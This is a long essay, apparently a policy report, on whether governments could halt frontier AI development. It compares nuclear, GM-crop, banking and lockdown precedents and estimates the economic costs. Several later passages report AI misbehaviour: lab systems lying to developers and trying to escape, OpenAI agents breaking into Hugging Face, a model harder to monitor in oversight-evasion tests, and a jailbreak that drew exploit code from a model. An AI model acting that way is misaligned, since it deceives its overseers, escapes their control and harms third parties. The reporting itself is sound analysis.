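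The media researchers Dorothee Arlt and Jens Wolling found that German opposition to nuclear energy rose from 31% before the Fukushima accident to 73% a year later. But an earlier government had already begun a phase-out in 2002, and Merkel announced its reversal only in 2010, according to DW's *Germany agrees on nuclear energy company payout*. After the accident, Germany returned to a policy it had only just abandoned, which is a smaller change than halting AI would be.

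The plants' owners sued. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the phase-out was legal but that the state owed partial compensation, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In March 2021, ten years after the accident, the government agreed to pay four utilities €2.4 billion, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*. The Swedish company Vattenfall got €1.42 billion of this. It had reportedly claimed almost €4.7 billion before an international tribunal, according to Greentech Media's *Germany settles nuclear phase out legal disputes for 2.9b*. A government can therefore close a rich, well-organized industry and compensate it later, at least where the courts accept its reasons.

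Nuclear power was a small industry by GDP share. German reactors produced 133 terawatt-hours in a year, worth about €16 billion at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 0.6% of GDP. Closing them mattered because so much else ran on electricity. Both countries could get through it because they had other power stations and could buy fuel abroad. France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, kept them running after the same accident. French voters had also been friendlier to nuclear power, so dependence may not be the whole explanation, but the contrast fits Collingridge's account better than it fits a GDP threshold.

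### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered, for example to help them survive weedkiller or resist insects. The European Union approved several in the 1990s, but after October 1998 approved no new ones for more than five years. In June 1999, five governments declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules for labeling and tracing.

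The food scares of those years involved mad cow disease, which had spread to people through beef, and dioxin in Belgian chicken feed. They convinced many Europeans that officials managed food risks badly, and this distrust hurt GM crops even though GM crops had not caused a disaster. People alarmed by one harm can evidently turn against a technology that did not cause it.

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delay at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006. By then the EU had begun to approve GM products again, mostly for import, but few European farmers grew them. A 2015 law let member states ban cultivation in their own territory, and more than half did. The EU has since moved to loosen its rules for plants made with newer gene-editing methods. Seed companies received no compensation for lost sales.

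Europe imposed this halt alone. By 2000, American farmers were already planting GM seed on about half their soybean land. Europe could bear a halt on new GM crops because most of the lost profits would have gone to American seed companies, and because governments still allowed imports of the GM soy that Europe's existing livestock industry depended on for feed.

A 2024 forum post arguing for a global pause on AI uses the nuclear and GM cases to show that public opposition can defeat large industries. It puts the yearly output of Germany's nuclear plants at about $21 billion, the value of the engineering company Siemens at about $100 billion, and that of the largest GM seed company of the 1990s at about $47 billion. It compares these figures with a global AI market of $196 billion in 2023 and an $80 billion valuation for OpenAI, and concludes that the sizes are roughly comparable from some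 perspectives.

The figures mix annual sales with the values of whole companies, and they compare a global AI market with German nuclear output. Siemens also made trains and medical scanners, and it did not own the reactors. The leading AI companies have grown so much since 2024 that the comparison would look much less favorable today. The author concedes that AI's potential is probably unprecedented and that the industry and its lobby are growing.

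Timing explains the GM case better than size does. One LessWrong commenter contrasted GM crops with fossil fuels, which are built into the whole economy and slow to replace. Governments could restrict GM crops without large immediate costs because few people relied on them yet. A halt to AI training has part of this advantage, since nobody depends on a model that does not exist. But investors have already paid for the data centers that would train it, and in the United States those investors are domestic and can vote and lobby.

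### The banks in 2008

Finance and insurance made up about 7% of American GDP before the financial crisis, more than twice the car industry's share in 1940. On September 15, 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Banks stopped trusting one another to repay loans, and officials feared that companies would soon be unable to borrow for payroll.

President George W. Bush's administration asked Congress for $700 billion to support the banks. Many voters were furious, and on September 29 the House of Representatives rejected the plan by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 share index fell almost 9% that day. The House passed a revised version on October 3, 18 days after Lehman's failure. Ireland's government went further by guaranteeing about €440 billion of bank debts, more than twice the country's GDP, and two years later it needed a rescue itself.

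The US Treasury put about $245 billion into banks and got back more than that. Shareholders in some of the banks lost heavily, and Congress passed stricter rules in 2010. But the industry survived, and some of the largest banks grew because they had bought failing rivals.

In 2008, as in March 2020, leaders believed that severe harm was close and set aside their usual objections to government spending, but they propped up the banks rather than closing them. They thought the harm would come from banks ceasing to operate, whereas officials in 2020 thought that letting businesses operate would spread it. A perceived emergency thus makes governments willing to take expensive and unpopular steps, but whether they close an industry or prop it up depends on what they fear.

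Fear of an industry's collapse can even lead a government to halt it briefly. In March 1933, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States for about a week to save them from panicked withdrawals, and most soon reopened. So the bank rescues of 2008 do not show that banking was too large to stop, since governments had no reason to want it stopped for long.

The lockdown argument's fifth premise, that a government could come to see AI as an emergency, is therefore too broad. If an AI system caused a disaster, officials might fear the next model and halt training. If AI companies could not repay what they had borrowed for data centers, officials might fear a recession and support the companies, whether or not anyone had called them "too big to fail". An alarming incident could also raise both fears by causing AI shares to crash, and a halt would then reduce one danger while making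 the other worse. Sacks was asking officials to think of AI as they thought of the banks when he warned that a reversal "would risk recession".

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Size | Trigger | Speed | Duration | Compensation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cars | Under 3% of GDP | Attack on the US | 8 weeks | 3 years 5 months | War orders for carmakers, some aid for dealers | Resumed in 1945 |
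| Nuclear, Japan | Over 25% of electricity | Accident at home | 14 months | Almost total until 2015 | Mostly higher bills | Partial restart |
| Nuclear, Germany | About 25% of electricity, 0.6% of GDP | Accident abroad | Days for 7 reactors, 12 years for all 17 | Permanent so far | €2.4 billion, ten years later | Complete |
| GM crops, EU | Very small in Europe | Scares about other foods | About a year | Over 5 years for approvals | None | Imports approved, little grown |
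| US banks | About 7% of GDP | Industry near collapse | 18 days to a rescue | No halt | Banks received capital | Survived under stricter rules |

Banking had the largest GDP share in the table and was the only industry that governments protected, which fits the idea of an economic-size threshold. But the activities that governments closed in 2020 had a combined share more than twice as large as banking's. Every industry in the table was smaller than that total, so these cases cannot show that governments would halt anything bigger. Unlike the lockdowns, they do show that a halt can last for years. The long halts left people with a tolerable substitute, such as old cars, imported gas or ordinary seed. Existing AI models would be the substitute during a halt to training.

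Five rows are far too few to support a rule, and people who write about halting AI tend to pick the same famous examples. Industries that governments considered stopping and then left alone attract less attention. A fuller list would include France's reactors, as well as cigarettes and coal, which kill many people every year and remain legal in most countries. The car industry is also listed in the table as halted, although its factories were busier in 1943 than in 1940. If that counts as a change of product instead, the only halts left are nuclear power and GM crops, both of which had far smaller shares of GDP than the banks.

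## Would halting AI cost more or less than a lockdown?

AI's share of GDP is much smaller than that of the banks governments rescued in 2008, and the gap with the activities they closed in 2020 is even wider, but its stock-market value is larger than that of either. National accounts don't list AI separately, so every figure for its size is an estimate, and people who argue about a halt can choose one anywhere from 1% to 40%.

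### AI's size in late 2026

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) gives the best estimate of AI's share of US GDP. It treats all of America's AI computing as if it took place on an island that buys electricity and labor from the mainland and sells AI services back. The island's GDP in 2025 was about $250 billion, or 0.8% of the country's. That is similar to the yearly revenue of American passenger airlines. The island's GDP had grown by about 145% in a year, and if it grew as fast again in 2026, it would reach about $610 billion, almost 2% of US GDP. The island excludes American companies that design chips or build data centers, so a broader definition would give a larger share.

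Investment is easier to observe. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, estimates that American spending on data centers and the equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. He notes that companies would have built some of this without AI, but the spending is 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Columbia Business School reports that Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor, expects spending on AI infrastructure to average about 2.8% of GDP over the whole buildout, more than railroad spending at its peak.

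Sacks credited AI with 75% of GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026. GDP counts only domestic production, and American data centers use many imported chips. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), therefore subtracts imports of computers and parts. According to Axios, the paper estimates that AI-related spending accounted for 0.73 percentage points of that quarter's 2.1% growth, or about a third.

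Other estimates vary widely. The investment firm Apollo estimates that AI added 1.3 percentage points to recent U.S. growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Goldman Sachs estimates only about 0.1 points, because so much of the money goes abroad, according to 方's Taiwanese news report *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩* (2026).

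Even if economists agreed on how much AI contributes to growth, its share of growth would swing from quarter to quarter because total growth does. The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 and 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). A contribution of 0.73 percentage points would have been more than three times total growth in the first of those quarters and about a sixth of it in the second.

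AI looks largest when measured by its share of the stock market. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* tied roughly 40% of the American market to AI. AI shares fell sharply that autumn. The S&P 500 lost 4.4% in early November after midterm voters backed limits on data centers (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). By November 20 it was more than 10% below its October high (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*). If AI shares lost 20% over those weeks and all others lost 4%, AI's share of the market would have dropped from 40% to about 36%.

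The table compares these figures with those for the activities that governments closed in 2020. It uses the estimate that an Italian-style lockdown would stop 18% of American value added, and assumes that the closed businesses had been investing and growing at the same rate as the rest of the economy.

| Measure | AI in the United States | Activities closed in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP | 0.8% in 2025, perhaps 2% in 2026 | About 18% |
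| Yearly investment | 1.3% to 2.5% of GDP | About 2.4% of GDP |
| Share of GDP growth | About a third in early 2026 | About 18% |
| Share of the stock market | 35% to 40% | Probably under 18%, since many were small private businesses |

AI's share of GDP would have to grow about ninefold to match that of the activities governments closed. The lockdown argument's third premise, that AI's share is smaller, is therefore well supported when AI is compared with those activities. It is less secure when AI is compared only with the output lost because of the orders, which was somewhere between 1% and 4.5% of American GDP in the second quarter of 2020.

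Someone who believes an industry can grow too large to halt could measure size by growth or stock-market value instead. AI is larger than the closed sectors on those measures, so the lockdowns would no longer be a counterexample. But a threshold based on share prices needs its own justification, because prices can fall by a tenth in six weeks without a shutdown, as they did that autumn.

### Training and existing models

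In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes a plan in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, as well as research that would help developers get around the limit. People could keep using existing models. Barnett's main reason is that these models are not yet dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe or to build a successor that could. A ban on using them would also be much harder to enforce, since running them takes so few chips, and it would give up most of the economic benefit of AI.

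This cheaper kind of halt depends on inspectors being able to tell whether a data center is training a new model or running an old one. Barnett thinks the technology for this still has to develop beyond prototypes. If rival states did not trust it, he writes, their last resort might be to power off the chips and let each other's inspectors check. The halt would also cost more if a company had trained a catastrophically dangerous model before the halt began, because governments would then have to control how people used models as well.

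Korinek and McKelvey estimate that in 2025, AI training and research used about $110 billion worth of computing, while AI services earned about $164 billion. Companies reveal little about how they divide their computing, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed an equal split. On that assumption, a ban on all training would have stopped an activity worth about 0.4% of GDP, and a ban on frontier training alone would have stopped less. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing, though it expects OpenAI and Anthropic's share to grow.

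Switching off existing models would also disrupt the people and firms that use them, though even that might be bearable for now. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI use is growing quickly but that most American firms still use it lightly or not at all. The disruption would be harder to bear for a hospital or bank that had rebuilt its work around AI.

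### The loss of output

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI investment runs at 2% of GDP and that a halt to training cuts it in half for three years. The lost spending is

0.02 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.03,

or 3% of one year's GDP, before knock-on effects. A lockdown that cut output by 22% for three months would cost 5.5% of a year's GDP, and the whole loss would come in a single quarter. The halt would take away 1% a year, which most people would experience as a slower economy.

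It is reasonable to guess that a halt would cut investment in half if training uses about half of AI computing and the halt stops nearly all training. Investment could fall further at first, because companies could serve customers with their many idle training chips and might buy no new ones for a year or more. If investment stopped for all three years, the loss would be 6% of a year's GDP.

American GDP would fall by much less than the spending, however. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra data center spending goes on imports. On that assumption, cutting spending by 3% of GDP would lower domestic output by about 0.75% of a year's GDP. The closure orders alone cost the United States a similar amount in the spring of 2020, about 0.25% to 1.1% of a year's GDP. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, who cannot vote in American elections, would bear much of the remaining loss.

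Furman also used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to test what would happen if the boom ended by itself. In the simulation, the data center buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The accompanying rise in share prices made people richer and led them to spend more, which brought the total to about 0.6%. If the buildout ended and those gains on shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession", which contradicts Sacks's warning.

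The effect is small partly because the boom has held back other activity. According to Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), construction companies in some places cannot find workers. High interest rates have also depressed housing. Spending on nonresidential building other than data centers and power projects fell by 13% over the past year after adjusting for costs, according to Furman. If AI companies built less, interest rates would probably fall and some of that other work would resume.

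Furman warns that this is only one model, and the decline it describes is fairly orderly. AI companies increasingly fund data centers with money from private lenders and other outside investors, which, as Columbia Business School points out, spreads the risk through the financial system. A sudden government order could leave some of those borrowers unable to repay, and a chain of defaults might well cause the recession that does not occur in the simulation. A government could reduce this danger by announcing limits in advance and letting companies finish what they had started, as the War Production Board let carmakers do in January 1942, but in an emergency it might not have time.

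### The loss to investors

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, estimated in 2026 how far share prices would fall if AI were halted. He wanted to protect his own savings and to judge how strongly people would oppose a halt. In his central estimate, the S&P 500 would drop 27.8% at once, a loss of about $20 trillion. Companies that train frontier models would lose 69% of their value, chip companies 56%, and the large cloud companies 34%. Companies outside AI would lose 12% but recover almost all of it within a year.

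In McCluskey's scenario, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and an international agency restricts development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, and capabilities advance a fifth as fast as they otherwise would. Afterward, regulators allow progress at about half the unrestricted pace. He also assumes that without the restrictions, investors in 2028 would expect GDP growth to reach 30% a year by 2040, and that AI shares would not be in a bubble beforehand.

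The last two assumptions probably make the losses larger, since investors who expect less from AI have less to lose. The immediate fall shrank to 18.9% when McCluskey made AI less central to growth and less dependent on new training runs, and grew to 35.9% when he made it more central and more dependent. The length of the halt made little difference, with a fall of 27.5% for one year and 29.6% for four, presumably because much of the loss comes from the slower progress that investors would expect afterward.

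Governments have gone ahead with closures during a crash of this size. The S&P 500 fell 34% between February 19 and March 23, 2020, the weeks in which most rich countries closed their schools, shops and workplaces. But share prices had regained their peak by August, helped by central banks and government spending, whereas McCluskey expects the index to still be down 17.6% a year after an AI halt. Leaders in 2020 could also blame the crash on the virus, while a president who ordered an AI halt would have caused the resulting crash. According to Axios, a third of American wealth depends on those shares.

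AI companies have an interest in making leaders worry about the cost of a halt. In late 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's borrowing, though the company soon retreated from the idea. Anton Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* argues that the main attraction was always seeming too big to fail, rather than actually being rescued. A company that seems too big to fail can warn politicians that withdrawing their support would crash the market, and can reassure lenders that the government would not let it collapse. OpenAI's many deals with other companies and foreign governments also create partners who would argue on its behalf.

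Leicht doubts that this would win OpenAI a rescue. He argues that governments rescue companies for their jobs or strategic value, not their stock-market value. Carmakers got help in 2009 because they employed many voters in Michigan, and the aircraft maker Lockheed got help in 1971 because the armed forces needed the company. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, where presidential elections aren't close. If it failed, other companies could take over its data centers and staff. AI is also unpopular enough that a rescue could hurt the politicians who approved it.

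Most of this applies to a halt too, since an industry with few workers and little public sympathy has fewer defenders. Strategic value is the exception. Leicht points out that a collapse would make AI look less important, because companies that could not meet their revenue forecasts would seem to have oversold it. But a government would consider a halt when AI had become alarmingly capable, which would give officials strong reason to believe in its strategic value. The industry might therefore find it easier to fight off a halt than to get a rescue.

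### What avoiding the risk is worth

Some economists have used the pandemic to estimate how much spending to reduce the risk from AI would be justified. The best-known attempt is *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), by Charles Jones of Stanford. Jones notes that Americans in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, when they faced a virus with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of a catastrophe from AI is at least that large.

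He then applies a method that American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000 per person. GDP per person is about $85,000, so by this reasoning Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's income to avoid a 1% risk of dying from AI. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, they could spread the cost over that period at about 5% of GDP a year.

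How much they should actually spend depends on whether the spending works. In Jones's model, if s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years of consumption for the value of a life, the right-hand side is 0.018, so s is about 1.8%. A fuller version with his central assumptions gives 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. Across a wide range of assumptions, his average answer was above 8%. The best amount was zero in some cases, mainly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

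Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer, so his model does not evaluate a halt. But the cost of a halt can still be compared with the value of a life. In the illustration above, three years of halved investment cost 3% of a year's GDP, or about $2,550 per person. By the agencies' method, that would be worth paying if the halt lowered each person's risk of death by 0.026 percentage points, about 1 in 4,000.

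This estimates what a halt would be worth but leaves open whether any government would impose one. Jones's own work on the pandemic shows how much the sacrifice a calculation justifies can differ from the one a country makes. In 2020 he and two colleagues calculated that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid COVID-19 altogether, assuming that it would kill 0.44% of them. They gave up 4%, and he doubts that even that was the right amount.

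The 4% is also a poor measure of what governments imposed, because it includes voluntary distancing. Jones attributes the loss to individuals who limited their own activity, citing Goolsbee and Syverson. If government orders caused between an eighth and a half of the loss, they cost 0.5% to 2% of GDP.

### The growth a halt would give up

Lockdowns cost several months of output, and then growth resumed. American GDP had passed its pre-pandemic level by mid-2021, although children who missed school may earn less for decades. Halting AI could cost far more if AI comes to drive most economic growth.

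One opponent of a pause compares it to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology, but most later inventions depended on it. Simple models of growth predict that AI able to replace human labor would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast. People who want a pause often say they support all technology except AI. The opponent argues that this will sound less convincing once AI produces nearly all new technology and most improvements in living standards.

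The loss from a halt depends almost entirely on how much growth AI would have added. Suppose that GDP grows by 2% a year without further AI progress and that a halt lasts three years. If AI would have raised growth to 2.5%, the halt costs about 3% of one year's GDP in total, the same as in the investment example. If AI would have raised growth to 10%, the halt costs about 52%, far more than any lockdown did. The economy would also end the three years 20% smaller than it could have been, and if growth then rose to 10%, the gap would stay about the same.

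The second case is still a forecast. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on American productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has other causes. A halt to training would not stop all growth from AI, because firms would still be learning to use the models they had. McCluskey expects robots to transform the economy at roughly the same pace with or without a halt, because he thinks today's AI is nearly intelligent enough to control them. Others reply that developers also need large amounts of computing to train robots, often in simulations, so limits on chips would slow that work.

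By Jones's method, even a halt that cost 52% of a year's GDP, or about $44,000 per person, would be justified if it lowered the risk of death by 0.44 percentage points. But AI might also save lives by speeding up medical research. In earlier work, Jones found that if AI reduces mortality, people should be willing to accept fairly large risks to get it. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer will weigh the deaths a halt might prevent against those it might cause by delaying a cure.

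Politicians seldom lose elections over growth that never happened. European governments suffered little politically for the GM crops their farmers did not grow, and voters might be as indifferent to a halt to AI. Investors are different, because they pay today for profits they expect in ten or twenty years. McCluskey estimates that a two-year halt would forgo AI revenue worth $112 trillion in today's money by 2040, and the fall in share prices he estimates follows largely from that loss. The lost growth could therefore become a political problem on the day a halt was announced, long before it appeared in GDP figures.

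AI may not stay small for long if the optimists about growth are right. The economists Jessica and Jonathan Wachter asked how productive AI would have to become to justify what companies are spending on data centers. *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, Windfall Trust's summary of their work, reports that AI that productive would raise GDP in 2030 by between 5% and 58% and make the AI sector between 8% and 39% of the economy. The companies may be wrong about their prospects. But at 39%, AI's share of GDP would be about twice the share that an Italian-style lockdown would have closed in the United States, and the lockdowns would no longer show that governments can halt something so large.

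## Can AI be seen as an emergency before it does visible harm?

By Collingridge's reasoning, a halt would be easiest before AI has done any great damage, which is also when it is hardest to justify. In March 2020, officials published death counts every day. If deaths double every three days, ten a day become about a thousand a day in 20 days, so ministers could estimate how much time they had. Nobody can make a similar projection for an AI catastrophe. The disaster that worries many AI researchers, in which people lose control of highly capable systems, has caused no casualties so far and may give no usable warning.

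The lockdown argument's fifth premise is that a government could come to see AI as an emergency as grave as COVID-19. The objection is that governments may not see it that way until AI does visible harm. Earlier cases answer this only in part. New Zealand locked down before its first death and Germany closed reactors without an accident of its own, but both governments had already seen the harm abroad, in Italy and Japan. A catastrophe that struck every country at once would give no government that warning. Europe's block on GM crops is a better counterexample because GM crops had not caused a disaster anywhere, though few Europeans stood to lose anything from the block.

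### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an event that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. The idea comes from John Kingdon, who thought that officials often ignore a problem until a crisis or disaster draws their attention to it. Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly so that researchers could test the idea. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why only some disasters change policy.

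*Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (Mowl, 2005) defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that does harm or reveals future harm. The harm falls mainly on one place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at the same time.

An event can qualify without any deaths, so an AI incident that only revealed a future danger could count. The timing condition is harder to meet. After an earthquake, voters see the damage before officials can prepare an explanation. An AI company usually learns of an incident first and can decide when and how to describe it. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and four weeks later it still had not published a full technical account.

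A focusing event does not guarantee a new policy either. One theory is that a disaster removes doubt about what the problem is and gives advocates stronger arguments, so governments act sooner. Birkland (2018) calls this theory appealing but thinks it needs careful examination. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia entry, says focusing events open a "window of opportunity" for change but work differently in different fields and at different times.

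### The argument over warning shots

In debates about AI, a warning shot is an incident alarming enough to change policy but not itself catastrophic. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares advise against waiting for one. They expect that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone, and they want governments to halt frontier AI development now.

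Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the warnings will probably be ambiguous. In laboratory tests, AI systems have already lied to their developers and tried to escape. Some people predicted around 2010 that such behavior would make the whole world take notice, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe the actual response as "a collective shrug". The systems misbehaved only some of the time and in artificial settings, so each case had a reassuring explanation. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. An epidemic at a tenth of its peak, by contrast, already fills about a tenth as many hospital beds.

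They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a clear disaster. A superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to respond, so any disaster that people survive will probably come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to create a disease, companies could reply that the real danger was who used the AI, or that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself.

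Yudkowsky and Soares use the pandemic as their example of a wasted warning. Before 2020, some biosecurity experts worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or contagious in the laboratory. Researchers still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. In August 2025 the research was still largely unrestricted worldwide, though the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

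Few scientists do gain-of-function research, and banning it would cost the economy almost nothing. Yet governments that had closed restaurants and factories let it continue, so being small evidently does not make an industry easy to stop. The lockdowns were a response to a disease that was already spreading, and governments did much less about a possible source of the next one. Like a ban on gain-of-function research, a halt to AI training would have to address a harm that had not yet happened.

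One writer on LessWrong is much more optimistic about the public. The writer thinks a society too unconcerned to do anything substantial about AI is not far from one so upset that getting rid of advanced AI chips would seem moderate. People who took the danger seriously would prefer a complete stop, the writer argues, because it is easy to understand and doesn't require trusting experts or governments to manage a very powerful technology. Many would also want a stop for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs or dislike of a future in which people no longer matter.

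Opinion in Britain did move this fast in 2020. But Sweden and Japan relied mainly on voluntary measures, which shows there was more middle ground than the LessWrong writer expects with AI.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any event will alarm people enough in time, while the LessWrong writer describes what people would demand once they were alarmed. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in several governments had prepared for it. They compare this to the American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government and used the September 11 attacks as their opportunity. Europe's rejection of GM crops after unrelated food scares is a similar case.

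### Restrictions on new models in June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a Commerce Department directive barring it from giving access to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both versions for everyone that night but kept its older models running, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

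Officials were reacting to a research report rather than to deaths. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was minor because every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it was right, the government took a leading AI model off the market over something that several models still on sale could do.

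The restriction ended in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organizations. The company also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted its controls on Fable on June 30, and users regained access the next day. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to future models. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) judged that the market had otherwise returned to where it was before the directive.

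Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company did not want this arrangement in the long run. The Commerce Department's AI testing center ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to the public in July.

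Officials gave differing accounts of the government's role in releasing AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When reporters wrote that the government had also cleared GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited a June 2 executive order that rules out mandatory licensing of AI models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*.

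Some observers doubted that fear of the technology was the real motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the directive in effect created an arbitrary licensing system, and that it was hard to distinguish concern about safety from an attempt to crush a disliked company. The request to OpenAI suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation.

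The directive is strong evidence that a high market value does not protect a company from a sudden order. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and it had filed confidentially to go public. The government still used existing export controls to take Anthropic's newest product off the market in one evening, much as Japanese officials had kept reactors shut by withholding permission to restart them.

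But the restrictions applied to release, not development. A long ban on releases would discourage training, since companies train models to sell them. Even a delay of a few weeks provoked protests. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the government's involvement "hugely bearish" for investors, and Sacks warned that the administration was abandoning its own strategy "at our peril".

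Both restrictions could end quickly because officials were worried about particular safeguards, which engineers could improve and evaluators could test. A halt meant to prevent a loss of control would be harder to end. Researchers do not yet have a reliable test of whether a much more capable model would stay under human control, so they could not reassure officials in three weeks.

### After the Hugging Face breach

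On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. The June restrictions had been about what human users might do with a model, but this incident was closer to a loss of control. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

The first responses were partly what Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted, in that OpenAI and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, both proposed more AI as the remedy. OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers did, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Delangue called for every defender to have broad access to AI.

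OpenAI also paused some of its own training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). Smaller runs continued, as did other research and work on customer products. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

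The breach was only one of the reasons. On August 7, OpenAI had determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "critical" hacking abilities. Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, the company had committed to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that its new security rules were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

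This threshold is the closest thing AI has had to the count of intensive care beds that helped force Britain's decision in 2020. OpenAI had defined it in advance and could test a model against it. But ministers could only add beds, not change what counted as a full hospital, while OpenAI ran the tests and decided what would follow. By mid-August it was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

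OpenAI did tighten its rules, and it estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. But the pause only delayed the work and did not change its direction. The company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, letting only a small group of trusted testers use the model's strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI described Astra as the product of its largest training run and acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

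President Trump did not order a pause. On September 13, after company leaders called for a joint slowdown, he warned against slowing AI but did not rule out some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and attempts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy". He also presented himself as a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*).

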